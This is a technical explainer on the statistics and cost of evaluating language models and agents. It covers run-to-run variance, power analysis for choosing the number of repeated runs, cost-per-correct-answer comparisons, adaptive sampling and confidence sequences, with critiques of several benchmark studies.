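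When Bai and colleagues ranked the four attempts at each task by cost, accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive attempts, agents more often went back to view and edit the same files. The repetition may not have caused the failures, since an agent that has misunderstood a task may both repeat itself and fail.

Agents are also poor at predicting their own costs. Bai and colleagues had each model inspect the task and estimate its token use before starting. The estimates had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use, and every model tended to underestimate. Much of the information needed to predict an attempt's cost appears only after the attempt starts. Ouyang and colleagues trained a separate forecaster that updates its estimate as the agent works. The forecaster's errors were on average no smaller than those of the best existing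 method before the agent started, but 28% smaller after the agent had made some calls.

### What higher spending buys

In *ReasonBENCH*, the most expensive model cost 236 times as much per run, on average, as the cheapest, and the average cost differed by a factor of 99 between strategies on the same model. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the six benchmarks. The last column is the average cost divided by the average score. Reasoning via Planning (RAP) is a tree search in which the model simulates the results of possible steps.

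| System | Score | Cost per item | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76% | $0.0195 | $0.026 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65% | $0.0015 | $0.002 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 23% | $0.0281 | $0.121 |
| Fleet of Agents, GPT-4.1 Nano | 45% | $0.0065 | $0.014 |
| RAP, GPT-4.1 Nano | 37% | $0.0107 | $0.029 |
| Chain-of-thought, GPT-4.1 Nano | 28% | $0.0003 | $0.001 |

DeepSeek R1 was the most expensive model and had the lowest score, while Gemini 3 Flash was the second most expensive and had the highest, so cost was an unreliable guide to quality. Chain-of-thought prompting was the cheapest of the six per correct answer, but that is little help to someone who needs answers to the 72% of items it usually gets wrong. *GABench* (2026), which tests agents on graph analysis, similarly found that models using more tokens did not systematically succeed more often.

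List prices do not reliably predict total cost. Chen and colleagues compared eight models in pairs on nine tasks, and in 21.8% of the comparisons the model with the lower list price cost more in total, mainly because it used more thinking tokens.

Potamitis and colleagues found that raising a model's reasoning effort increased its cost but did not reliably change its score. They ran GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash ten times at each setting, and output tokens rose with every increase in effort. They conclude that more effort does not help, but their data do not support so strong a claim. With ten runs, the typical confidence interval for a model's score was 3.2 points wide, so they could easily have missed a gain of about 2 points on one benchmark.

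The paper's cost consistency figures for strategies and models should be compared with caution because they use different units. The average deviation of cost from its mean is 1% to 10% for strategies and 58% to 125% for models, which suggests that models' costs are far less predictable. But the strategy table gives cents per run, while the model table gives dollars per item. The strategy table's value of 10.32 for one Tree of Thoughts variant matches the $0.103 per run given elsewhere in the paper. The model table's value of 0.0268 for DeepSeek R1 matches the cost of its average 3,822 output tokens at $7 per million.

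The large percentages for models must include cost differences between single attempts, items or benchmarks, because the costs of whole runs cannot vary that much. If the cost of DeepSeek R1's runs typically deviated by the listed 67%, its average cost would be uncertain by at least about 10%, even with 30 runs on each benchmark, but the published confidence interval is only ±2.6%. The percentages therefore do not show that models have less consistent costs than strategies.

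Potamitis and colleagues describe spending as heavy-tailed because the most expensive 10% of runs accounted for 52.4% of the total in the model comparison and 42.9% in the strategy comparison. But these totals combine cheap and expensive systems, so spending could be similarly concentrated even if each system's cost never varied between runs.

### Cost and failure together

Potamitis and colleagues call a run a *joint failure* if it scores below the benchmark's median score and costs more than the median cost, with both medians taken over all the systems compared. They report that only expensive systems are at risk of joint failure.

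The joint-failure rates follow largely from the definition. A system that always costs less than the median cannot have a joint failure, however low its scores are. GPT-4.1 Nano scored below the median in every run, yet its joint-failure rate was 0%. For a system that always costs more than the median, the joint-failure rate is the share of runs with below-median scores, which was 81.7% for DeepSeek R1 and 1.7% for Gemini 3 Flash. As with Run Noise, the rates would also change if the comparison included other systems.

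The researchers say the pattern holds under other thresholds, but one of their checks does not support this. In that check, they counted a joint failure only when a system's score was more than two standard deviations below its average and its cost more than two above. The rate was then at most 0.7% for any system, and zero for DeepSeek R1. This threshold is too strict to show much about how cost and failure are related.

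A better measure would show how much a system spends on successes and how much on failures. Suppose Systems E and F both solve 80% of items at an average cost of $0.10, so both cost $0.125 per solved item. System E spends $0.12 on each success and $0.02 on each failure. System F spends $0.05 on each success and $0.30 on each failure. Failures take up 4% of System E's spending and 60% of System F's. If the user stops every attempt at $0.10, System E solves nothing, while System F still solves 80% of items and its cost per solved item falls to $0.075.

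Testers could report the probability that an attempt succeeds within each of several budgets, and the share of spending that goes to failed attempts. They can calculate both from records of each attempt's cost and result. Both measures depend only on the system and the test items, not on which other systems are compared.

Real systems can resemble either example. Sonnet 5's wrong answers on Moon's illustrative problem were very cheap. The coding agents that Bai and colleagues studied generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks that every model failed than on the 230 that every model solved. The difference was about 2 million tokens per task for Kimi K2 but less than half a million for GPT-5. For agents whose failures are expensive, stopping at the right moment saves money. Ouyang and colleagues replayed recorded attempts and found that controlling the budget with their updated forecasts used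 21.3% fewer tokens on average than a fixed limit that let the same share of attempts finish.

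## How many repeated runs are enough

The right number of runs depends on what the tester wants to learn. The table shows what they can learn from different numbers of runs on a fixed benchmark when the run-to-run standard deviation is 1.5 points, the median in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. The two middle columns compare two systems that each have this standard deviation, assuming the tester already knows that value. The last column gives the range for the true standard deviation when the estimate from the runs is 1.5 points.

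| Runs per system | 95% interval for the mean | Smallest difference detected 80% of the time | Chance that the better of two systems 1 point apart scores higher | 95% range for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 5.9 points | 68% | – |
| 3 | ±3.7 points | 3.4 points | 79% | 0.8 to 9.4 |
| 5 | ±1.9 points | 2.7 points | 85% | 0.9 to 4.3 |
| 10 | ±1.1 points | 1.9 points | 93% | 1.0 to 2.7 |
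| 30 | ±0.6 points | 1.1 points | 99.5% | 1.2 to 2.0 |

Five runs can reveal a 3-point difference between two systems, but they give only a vague idea of how much either system varies.

### Narrowing the interval

On the fixed-benchmark reading, the 95% interval extends 1.96 × s/√R to each side of the mean, where s is the standard deviation of the run scores. For an interval of ±h, the tester therefore needs

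R = (1.96 × s/h)²

With s = 1.5, an interval of ±1 point takes 9 runs and ±0.5 points takes 35. The table's intervals are slightly wider because they use Student's t multipliers, which allow for the uncertainty in s.

If attempts are independent, s² = W/N, and the formula becomes

N × R = 1.96² × W/h²

so only the total number of attempts matters. With W = 0.06, as in the earlier example of 100 items, ±1 point takes about 2,300 attempts. The tester could make 23 runs of 100 items or about 5 runs of 500.

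Potamitis and colleagues recalculated their intervals using 3 to 30 runs. In their comparisons of models and of strategies, the median interval was about 5 points wide at 3 runs. It shrank to 3.2 points at 10 runs and 1.9 at 30 for models, and to 2.3 and 1.7 for strategies. Tripling the runs from 10 to 30 should divide the width by √3, or 1.73, as it did for the models. The strategies' intervals narrowed less, perhaps because the later runs varied more than the first ten.

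The 5-point interval width at three runs understates the uncertainty in the scores. In a standard percentile bootstrap of three runs, 1 resample in 27 (3.7%) consists of the lowest score repeated three times, and the same share consists of the highest. Both shares exceed the 2.5% that a 95% interval cuts off at each end, so the interval runs from the lowest score to the highest. If scores are distributed symmetrically, such an interval contains the true mean only 75% of the time.

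It is better to choose a target width for the interval first than to add runs until it seems to stop shrinking, as some testers do. The width is proportional to 1/√R, where R is the number of runs, so it never levels off, and whether its curve looks flat depends on the scale of the graph. Mukherjee and Ghosh (2025) ran Gemma 3 27B 32 times on *mmJEE-Eval*, their benchmark of 1,460 questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They judged that the width had stabilised by 7 runs and chose 10 to be safe. The width had fallen from 2.97 points at 3 runs to about 1.09 at 10, but it nearly halved again to 0.56 at 28.

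Mukherjee and Ghosh also excluded a small model, Granite Vision 3.2 2B, because its scores in 20 trials ranged from 5.88% to 29.41%. These scores equal 1/17 and 5/17, so the trials probably used only 17 or 34 questions. With so few questions, chance alone could produce a range that wide. On all 1,460 questions, the model's scores across runs would have a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point at most.

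### Detecting a difference

The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference. Suppose two systems have the same run-to-run standard deviation σ, and the tester runs each one R times. The difference between their mean scores then has a standard error of σ√(2/R). To be significant at the 5% level, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors.

If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed one would fall short half the time. For 80% power, the true difference Δ must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Setting Δ = 2.80 × σ√(2/R) and solving for R gives

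R = 2 × (2.80 × σ/Δ)²

If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, a tester needs 9 runs of each system to detect a 2-point difference with 80% power, and 36 to detect a 1-point difference. The standard deviations in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, so detecting a 1-point difference would take between 8 and 51 runs of each system. With 95% power and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 15 runs of each system.

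The formula assumes that the tester knows σ, which matters most when it gives a very small number of runs. For a 5-point difference and σ = 1.5, it gives two runs of each system. If the tester must estimate σ from the four scores, a t test detects the difference only about 45% of the time. Three runs of each system are enough to restore 80% power.

Before the first run, a tester can estimate how many runs are needed by using the upper limit on the standard deviation, √(m(1 − m)/N), where m is a rough guess at mean accuracy and N is the number of items. For 500 items and a mean of 31%, the limit is 2.1 points. Detecting a 2-point difference between two systems then takes at most 17 runs of each if attempts are independent.

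### How *ReasonBENCH* arrived at 30 runs

Potamitis and colleagues justify their 30 runs with a two-stage power analysis. They first calculate the largest run-to-run standard deviation at which a t test can detect a 5-point difference with 90% power at the 5% significance level, and get 2.1 points. This threshold depends on the number of runs in the t test, which they do not give. A threshold of 2.1 points corresponds to five runs of each system, and with 30 runs it would be 5.9 points.

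In the second stage, they assume a true standard deviation of 4 points and ask how many runs are needed to show that it exceeds 2.1. The test statistic is (R − 1)s²/2.1², which follows a chi-squared distribution if the true standard deviation is exactly 2.1. For 80% power, they need at least 9 runs, but they choose 30 to leave room for more demanding analyses.

The 9 runs are therefore enough to show that a noisy system's variability exceeds a threshold, but comparing two systems is a different aim. Detecting a 5-point difference between two systems with 90% power requires about 15 runs of each when the standard deviation is 4 points. So 30 runs are ample for the 5-point difference the researchers had in mind, although their two stages do not lead to 30.

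The assumed 4 points is also high for most of their data, since only 10 model-benchmark combinations and 9 strategy-benchmark combinations reached it. For planning, they also treat each score as a sum of independent and identically distributed successes. Items differ in difficulty, so the successes are not identically distributed, but the sum is still close to normal unless nearly all the items have success rates near 0 or 1.

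### Getting the ranking right

A tester who only wants to know which system is better can manage with fewer runs. The better system has the higher mean score with probability

Φ(Δ / (σ√(2/R)))

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. In the earlier comparison of ReAct and Fleet of Agents on HotpotQA, the better strategy won 77% of single runs. That win rate fits a gap of 3.1 points and a standard deviation of 3. With averages over three runs, the better strategy would lead 90% of the time, with five runs 95%, and with ten 99%.

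A long leaderboard is harder to rank correctly because every neighbouring pair must be in the right order. Eight systems make seven neighbouring pairs, so if each has a 5% chance of being reversed, the chance of at least one error could be as high as 35%. With the same gaps and standard deviations, getting the whole order right 95% of the time would take about 12 runs.

*Do Repetitions Matter?* (Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) compared model rankings from single runs with rankings based on three runs. Eight models, including Grok-4, Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, answered 105 mathematics problems in English and Spanish, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. Each model ran three times in each of these four conditions, at temperature 0.7. In 10 of the 12 single-run rankings, at least one pair of models was in a different order from the three-run ranking.

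Eight models make 28 pairs, and a ranking counted as unstable if even one pair reversed. A leaderboard with two nearly tied models will often fail this test, even if the rest of its order is stable. Every difference from the top model that was significant over three runs remained significant in a single run.

The researchers also report that a second run removed about 83% of the reversals, and they recommend two runs as a cost-effective default. This figure is probably too favourable because the three-run ranking they used as the standard includes the runs they were checking. If two models are exactly equal, their ranking from a single run will differ from the three-run ranking that includes it about 30% of the time. Averaging two of those runs lowers this to about 20%, but only because of the overlap. Either ranking would differ from one based on three fresh runs half the time. The three-run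 ranking had no reversals because the researchers compared it with itself. A fair test would need additional runs as the standard.

Although rankings became more stable, Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues found that the standard error fell by only 5% from one run to three. They describe the decrease as roughly following 1/√R, but that rule would give a fall of 42%. The small decrease is easier to explain if the standard error also reflects differences in difficulty between problems, which more runs would not reduce. If so, their mean intraclass correlation of 0.68 would imply a decrease of about 11%.

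### Estimating the variation itself

If run scores are roughly normal, the chi-squared distribution also gives a confidence interval for the true standard deviation. Its ends are multiples of the estimate s:

s × √((R − 1)/χ²)

where χ² takes the values that cut off the top and bottom 2.5% of the distribution with R − 1 degrees of freedom. The true standard deviation lies between 0.60 and 2.87 times the estimate with 5 runs, between 0.69 and 1.83 times with 10, and between 0.80 and 1.34 times with 30.

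Comparing two systems' standard deviations is even harder. If one standard deviation is 1.5 times the other, a tester needs nearly 50 runs of each system to detect the difference with 80% power. If it is twice the other, about 18 runs of each are enough. A leaderboard that ranked systems by the standard deviation of scores from ten runs would therefore often put them in the wrong order.

Item-level results give a much better estimate of the standard deviation of a run score than the scores from the same runs do. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 five attempts at each of 99 programming problems, they estimated its within-item variance W at 0.055, with a 95% interval of 0.033 to 0.077. Since the standard deviation of a run score is √(W/N), its interval is 0.78 to 1.19 times the estimate. This is narrower than the interval from 30 run scores, because each of the 99 problems provides evidence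 about how often the model's results change.

### More runs or more items?

So far the items have been fixed. On the population reading, the variance of the score falls from (B + W)/N with one run to B/N with unlimited runs. The ratio of the two is

(B + W)/B = 1 + W/B

which Zhou and colleagues call the variance ceiling. It is also 1/ρ, where ρ is the intraclass correlation. In the earlier example, with B = 0.18 and W = 0.06, the ceiling is 1.33. The confidence interval can therefore narrow by at most 1 − 1/√1.33, or 13%, however many runs the tester makes. Doubling the number of items would narrow it by 29%.

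Zhou and colleagues measured the ceiling for 14 models. The median was 1.34, at which unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by 14%. The ceilings ranged from 1.05 for Qwen-Turbo, whose interval could narrow by only 2%, to 1.71 for Gemini 3 Flash, whose interval could narrow by about 23%. The ceilings changed little when the researchers switched from a detailed prompt to a minimal one.

New items can cost more than new attempts, since someone has to write and check them. If each item costs c to obtain and each attempt costs a, the total cost is N(c + Ra). For a fixed budget, N is proportional to 1/(c + Ra), so the tester should minimise

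(B + W/R) × (c + Ra) = Bc + Wa + BaR + Wc/R

Only the last two terms depend on R. Their sum is smallest when Ba = Wc/R², which gives the best number of runs:

R* = √(Wc/(Ba))

Suppose an item costs $200 in expert time and an attempt costs $2, with W/B = 1/3 as in the example. The best number of runs per item, R*, is then √(100/3), or about 6. If an attempt costs $50 instead, R* is about 1.2, so the tester should run each item once and spend the rest of the budget on new items. One run is also best if only attempts cost money and more items are available. If no more items are available, the tester can only add runs of the existing ones.

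Using a ratio W/B of 0.28, Zhou and colleagues calculate that repetition becomes worthwhile when an item costs more than about 3.5 times as much as an attempt, the point where R* passes 1. But the number of runs must be whole, so two runs beat one only when c/a exceeds 2B/W, or about 7. The researchers' choice of five runs is optimal when an item costs about 88 times as much as an attempt. Misjudging this cost does little harm. If an item costs ten times that amount, five runs make the interval only 1.3% wider than the best design would, and if it costs a tenth of that amount, 9% wider.

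### Estimating W and B from a pilot

A tester needs W and B to calculate the ceiling and the best number of runs, and one run is not enough to separate them. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend a pilot of two or three runs. To test this, they repeatedly split their problems in half, estimated the ceiling from two or three runs on one half, and compared it with the ceiling on the other half. The estimates were off by 0.18 to 0.27 on average. With all five runs the average error was still 0.16, so much of the error comes from differences between the two halves.

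These errors are large relative to a typical ceiling of 1.34. A pilot can show that repetition would help little, but it cannot measure the benefit precisely. Adding runs improves precision only moderately. The 95% interval for the ceiling was 0.54 wide with two runs, 0.39 with three and 0.33 with five.

Inspect Evals, a public collection of more than 70 tests built on the UK AI Security Institute's software, uses a larger pilot. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, describe running 100 random items ten times each. They calculate W and the variance of the items' average scores, and then choose a number of runs K large enough that

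W/K ≪ variance of the item averages

This inequality, which they take from Miller, calls for the remaining randomness to be much smaller than the differences between items, but it doesn't specify how much smaller. In the example, W is 0.06 and the variance of the item averages over ten runs is 0.186. If "much smaller" means at most a tenth, the tester needs four runs. For a benchmark of only 100 items, the pilot would take more attempts (1,000) than the evaluation it is meant to plan.

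The rule tells us when more runs stop improving an estimate for items in general, but not how many runs we need to detect a small difference on a fixed benchmark. More runs always help on a fixed benchmark because B does not enter the calculation.

Abbas and colleagues also report that, because of cost, contributors who add a test often run it on only a random subset, spending at most $100 or using 10 to 20% of the data. The result should be within 5% of the published score. If this means 5 percentage points, a correct implementation could easily fail the check. With 100 items and a true accuracy of 60%, one run has a standard error of 4.9 points if the items are treated as a random sample from a larger population, so it would miss by more than 5 points about 30% of the time. Adding items would reduce this error much more than rerunning the same 100, which would reduce it only slightly.

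### When repetition gains more

Repetition would have improved precision more in the tests by Zhou and colleagues if more problems had success rates near one half. If every item had the same success rate, the variance between items, B, would be zero. Another attempt at an old item would then be as informative as a new item, and there would be no ceiling on how much repetition could reduce the variance of mean accuracy. For Qwen-3.8-Max on *GameLogicBench*, the intraclass correlation is about 0.53, so repetition can reduce that variance by a factor of at most 1.9, which would narrow the confidence interval by up to 27%.

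Higher temperatures can have a similar effect. Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, compared with 0.3 for Zhou and colleagues, and found intraclass correlations from 0.48 to 0.86, which correspond to ceilings from 2.1 down to 1.2. The two studies used different models and problems, which could also explain the difference. GPT-4-family models changed their answers on about 35% of the problems and Grok-4 on about 10%, which suggests the choice of model also matters a great deal.

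Small competitions are a separate case because a tester cannot add problems to a past exam. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B's scores had a standard deviation of 4.8 points across runs. Detecting a 5-point difference between two models with this much variation takes 15 runs of each, and detecting a 2-point difference takes 91. Those 91 runs total 2,730 attempts per model, fewer than the 4,500 in nine runs of a 500-item benchmark.

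Repeated runs help most in paired comparisons. Pairing cancels much of the variation in difficulty between items, so the ratio of within-item to between-item variance is usually higher for the difference between two systems than for either score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* compared many pairs of models on MATH500 and found that the standard error due to the choice of items was typically less than half of that due to the randomness of the answers. The variance ratio was therefore typically at least 4, so enough repeated runs could cut the variance of the difference to a fifth or less and narrow its interval by 55% or more.

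The same paper describes two models trained from a common starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified as training progressed. The standard error due to the choice of items was about a sixth of that due to randomness in the predictions. With one prediction per item, the difference between the models was 1.7 standard errors, too small to be significant. Averaging over five consecutive training checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors. This averaging is not quite the same as rerunning a finished model, because the model changes between checkpoints.

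A developer testing a small change to one system can therefore gain a great deal from repeated runs, even if they barely narrow the interval around either version's score. Some measures also require a minimum number of attempts. Reporting pass^8, for example, requires at least eight attempts at every item.

### What an evaluation costs

Repeating runs costs very little for simple prompts to cheap models. At the average costs in *ReasonBENCH*, 30 runs of a 100-item benchmark cost about $1 with chain-of-thought prompting on GPT-4.1 Nano and $84 with DeepSeek R1, the most expensive model.

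Agents cost far more to evaluate. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public project that compares AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts, or about $1.84 per attempt. This covered one run of each combination of nine models and nine benchmarks.

Suppose a tester wants to compare two coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified at the same average cost per attempt. The costs below assume a standard deviation of 1.5 points and 80% power, and use the formula that treats this standard deviation as known.

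| Difference to detect | Runs per agent | Total attempts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2 | 2,000 | $3,680 |
| 2 points | 9 | 9,000 | $16,560 |
| 1 point | 36 | 36,000 | $66,240 |

Detecting a difference half as large costs four times as much. The price per attempt matters even more. On a 50-task version of the same benchmark, the leaderboard's runs cost between $4 and $1,600, or $0.08 to $32 per task. At those prices, detecting a 2-point difference would cost between $720 and $288,000.

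Hugging Face estimates that a statistically credible version of the whole leaderboard, with eight runs of each combination, would cost about $320,000. Eight runs would be more than needed to separate agents 10 points apart, but too few to separate agents 1 point apart. A tester could start with two or three runs of everything and add runs only for the close comparisons. But for a few benchmarks, even a second run is expensive. One evaluation on PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 research papers, costs about $9,500, so eight would cost $76,000.

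The $16,560 in the table pays for enough runs to detect a 2-point difference on those 500 tasks, but not on coding tasks in general. If the between-item variance of the difference is a quarter of its within-item variance, in line with the MATH500 results, a tester with nine runs of each agent could reliably detect a general difference of 3.6 points or more. Even with unlimited runs, the tester could not detect one below 3.0 points. If the tester could find another 1,000 comparable tasks, running each agent three times on all 1,500 would take the same number of attempts and make a difference of 2.6 points detectable.

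## Adaptive sampling: where to repeat and when to stop

The plans in the previous section give every item the same number of attempts, which the tester chooses before starting. In *adaptive sampling*, the tester uses the results so far to decide where further attempts will help most. The tester decides separately how many attempts each item gets, which items to use, and when to stop.

### Attempts in proportion to the noise

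Suppose the benchmark is fixed and item i gets nᵢ attempts. Let σᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) be the standard deviation of a single attempt. If the tester averages the attempts within each item and then across the N items, the variance of the estimated mean accuracy is

Var = (1/N²) × Σ σᵢ²/nᵢ

One more attempt at item i lowers the sum by σᵢ²/nᵢ − σᵢ²/(nᵢ + 1), which is roughly σᵢ²/nᵢ². If this gain were larger for one item than for another, moving an attempt between them would improve the estimate. The gains are therefore equal at the best allocation, so σᵢ/nᵢ is the same for every item:

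nᵢ ∝ √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

Statisticians call this *Neyman allocation*, after Jerzy Neyman. An item with a success rate of 0.9 (σ = 0.3) gets 60% as many attempts as one with a success rate of 0.5 (σ = 0.5). Items that the system always solves or never solves need no attempts.

Suppose a system always passes or always fails 80 of a benchmark's 100 items and has a 50% chance of passing each of the other 20, and the tester can make 1,000 attempts. With ten attempts per item, the sum in the formula is 20 × 0.25/10 = 0.5, so the variance is 0.00005 and the 95% interval is ±1.4 points. If all the attempts go to the 20 uncertain items, each gets 50 and the sum falls to 20 × 0.25/50 = 0.1. This cuts the variance to a fifth and the interval to ±0.6 points. If the tester also tries each of the other 80 items once, the uncertain items get 46 attempts each and the variance is 22% of its value under equal allocation.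 Equal allocation would need about 4,600 attempts to match that precision.

For any benchmark, the ratio of the ideal variance to the uniform one is

(Σ σᵢ)² / (N × Σ σᵢ²)

This ratio is 1 when all items are equally noisy, and small only when a few items produce most of the noise. If half the items had a success rate of 0.5 and the other half 0.9, the ideal allocation would reduce the variance by only 6%.

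When attempts differ in price and each attempt at item i costs cᵢ, applying the same argument to the gain per dollar gives nᵢ ∝ σᵢ/√cᵢ. An item that costs four times as much per attempt as another with the same σᵢ therefore gets half as many attempts.

### Finding the noisy items

The ideal allocation requires the success rates, which the tester is trying to measure. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, spend part of the budget on finding out which items are noisy. Their procedure has four steps:

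1. **Pilot.** Every item gets the same small number of attempts. For a benchmark of 100 items and an average budget of eight attempts per item, the pilot uses four.
2. **Estimate.** A statistical model estimates each item's variance, p(1 − p), from its own pilot results and from the pattern across the whole benchmark.
3. **Allocation.** Every item gets one new attempt. Each remaining attempt then goes to the item where it will reduce the estimated variance most.
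4. **Combination.** The final score is a weighted average of the pilot score and the score from the new attempts. The tester fixes the weight before the test starts.

The second step matters because four attempts give little information about one item's success rate. Shen and colleagues assume that the success rates follow a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1, and estimate its shape from all the pilot results. If most items passed every time or failed every time, the estimated distribution implies that an item with four passes is probably reliable. Under a beta(0.2, 0.2) distribution, which puts most items near 0 or 1, an item with two passes and two failures should get 2.4 times as many new attempts as an item with four passes. The ratio falls to 1.2 under a beta(2, 2) distribution, which puts most items near the middle.

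The fixed weight in the fourth step prevents a bias. Suppose a tester makes two attempts at an item with a success rate of 80%, adds eight more only if the first two results differ, and averages all the attempts. Two passes (64% of the time) give an estimate of 100%, mixed results (32%) give an average estimate of 74%, and two failures (4%) give 0%. Over many tests the estimate averages 88%, which is 8 points too high, because the tester stops after two passes but keeps going after mixed results. Shen and colleagues avoid this by calculating the second score only from new attempts. Both scores are then correct on average, and so is any weighted average of them whose weight does not depend on the results.

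To test the procedure, Shen and colleagues collected 1,024 answers to each of 1,418 problems from six Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The problems formed 18 groups, from mathematics competitions to programming tasks. The researchers treated the observed success rates as the true rates and calculated how precise each method would be on 107 combinations of model and problem group.

| Average attempts per item | Variance reduction | Ideal reduction | Equal allocation needed for the same precision |
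|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.8% | 59.3% | 9.4 |
| 16 | 19.9% | 60.1% | 20.9 |
| 32 | 27.0% | 60.5% | 47.0 |
| 64 | 33.6% | 60.7% | 107.2 |

The last column is a separate average, weighted by the number of items, so it does not follow exactly from the second.

Adaptive allocation reduces variance, but by far less than the ideal allocation would, because a short pilot identifies the noisy items only roughly and uses up some of the attempts. Interval width shrinks by an even smaller proportion, since it depends on the square root of the variance. For a 4-billion-parameter model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, 32 attempts per problem gave an interval of ±1.85 points, which adaptive allocation would narrow to about ±1.70.

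Sharing information between items accounts for part of the gain. When Shen and colleagues estimated each item's variance from its own pilot results alone, the reduction was at most 8.5%, even though they chose the pilot size and weight with hindsight. Under that rule, an item whose pilot results are four passes appears to have no variance and usually gets only one new attempt.

Adaptive allocation raised the variance of the estimate by up to 2.4% over equal allocation on one combination, a set of 100 mathematics problems of which 96 had success rates below 0.2 or above 0.8. Allocating with perfect knowledge of the success rates would have cut the variance by about 23%, but the pilot was too short to find the few noisy problems.

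Adaptive sampling also takes longer, because the final allocation has to wait for the slowest pilot answer. Shen and colleagues reduce the delay by starting some new attempts early, based on partial pilot results, and discarding any the final allocation doesn't need. With an average of eight attempts per item, the adaptive test took 11% longer than equal allocation. Adding attempts to equal allocation until it was about as precise took only 4% longer, so the adaptive method was not worth using. With 64 attempts, the adaptive test took 7% longer, while equal allocation with enough added attempts to be about as precise took 43% longer. The researchers measured each time only once and did not include scoring.

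### Choosing which items to use

A tester with thousands of questions may not have the budget to run a model on each one even once. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) presents a method called Factorized Active Querying, which uses earlier models' results to choose questions.

They start with a table of which past models answered which questions correctly. They describe each model by a list of numbers, u, and each question by another list, v, and fit both lists so that

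P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u·v))

agrees with the table as well as possible. The product u·v is large when a model is strong in the skills that a question requires. For a new model, Wu and colleagues keep the question lists and begin with the average u of the past models. They then draw a question at random, see whether the model answers it correctly, update u and draw again. Early on, they favour questions that reveal most about u. Later they favour questions with a large √(p̂(1 − p̂)), where p̂ is the predicted probability of a correct answer. This is the Neyman rule again, applied to the choice of questions. Every question keeps some chance of selection.

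The predictions could be wrong, so the method corrects them. If the draw selects question j with probability qⱼ and the result is zⱼ (1 or 0), that query gives the estimate

average prediction + (zⱼ − p̂ⱼ) / (N × qⱼ)

The final score is the average of these estimates. Since question j comes up with probability qⱼ, the correction is on average

Σ qⱼ × (zⱼ − p̂ⱼ)/(N × qⱼ) = (1/N) × Σ (zⱼ − p̂ⱼ)

which is exactly the error in the average prediction. Bad predictions therefore make the interval wider but do not bias the score.

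Wu and colleagues tested this on about 4,400 models from a public leaderboard, using the older half as historical data and the newer half as the new models to evaluate. With complete records for the older models, the method needed a fifth to a quarter as many queries as random selection to get an interval of the same width. On MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 knowledge questions, 1,500 queries chosen by the method gave the same precision as about 7,500 chosen at random. The 95% intervals contained the true score close to 95% of the time.

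The savings depend on the past results available. With only 0.1% of them, the advantage was modest, and it disappeared at the two largest budgets on one of the two sets of benchmarks. On a benchmark with no past results, predictions transferred from MMLU-Pro matched the precision of at most 1.32 times as many random queries. Wu and colleagues state that without useful prior information, the method cannot be expected to beat random selection. The reported savings also exclude the extra queries to other models needed to tune the method.

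Wu and colleagues address a different problem from Shen and colleagues. They treat each question as having one fixed result for a given model and skip most of the benchmark's questions. This reduces the work needed to estimate the average score, but it does not measure whether the model would give the same answer to a question twice.

### Checking an interval more than once

Wu and colleagues fix the number of queries in advance. A tester who instead stops when the results look good enough can't rely on an ordinary 95% interval. It misses the true value 5% of the time if the tester calculates it once, but every further check is another chance to miss. If the scores are normally distributed with a known standard deviation, and the tester recalculates the interval after each of ten equal batches, at least one of the ten intervals will miss the true value 19% of the time. With 100 batches, the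 figure is 37%. A tester who compares two equally good systems and stops as soon as the interval for the difference excludes zero will therefore report a false winner much more than 5% of the time.

Stopping when the interval is narrow enough can still distort the result, but it is less harmful because the decision does not depend directly on which system is ahead. *SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026), a guide to testing language models on software engineering, recommends recalculating an ordinary interval after every run and stopping once it reaches a target width. In its example, two models repeatedly attempted all 164 HumanEval problems, with a minimum of 30 runs and a target width of 1 point. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, whose run scores had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, stopped after 30 runs, while a small Qwen model with a standard deviation of 2.0 points needed 67.

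This rule stops early when the runs so far happen to lie close together, which is when the estimated standard deviation is most likely to be too low. The reported intervals are therefore somewhat too narrow on average. The effect should be small if the minimum is 30 runs, but it could be serious if the minimum is three. Ortin advises testers to report the stopping rule and assess it together with the coverage of the interval.

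A *confidence sequence* solves the problem in general. It is a series of intervals, one after each attempt, with a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value. The tester can check as often as they like and stop at any time. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) builds such sequences for benchmark scores.

One of their constructions uses imaginary bets. For every possible accuracy m, a gambler starts with $1 and bets that the true accuracy is not m. After each attempt at a randomly chosen item, the gambler's money is multiplied by

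1 + λ(x − m)

where x is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ is the size of the bet. If the true accuracy is m, then x − m is zero on average and the game is fair. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, someone who starts with $1 in a fair game and cannot go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The confidence sequence therefore consists of all the values of m for which the gambler has not yet reached $20.

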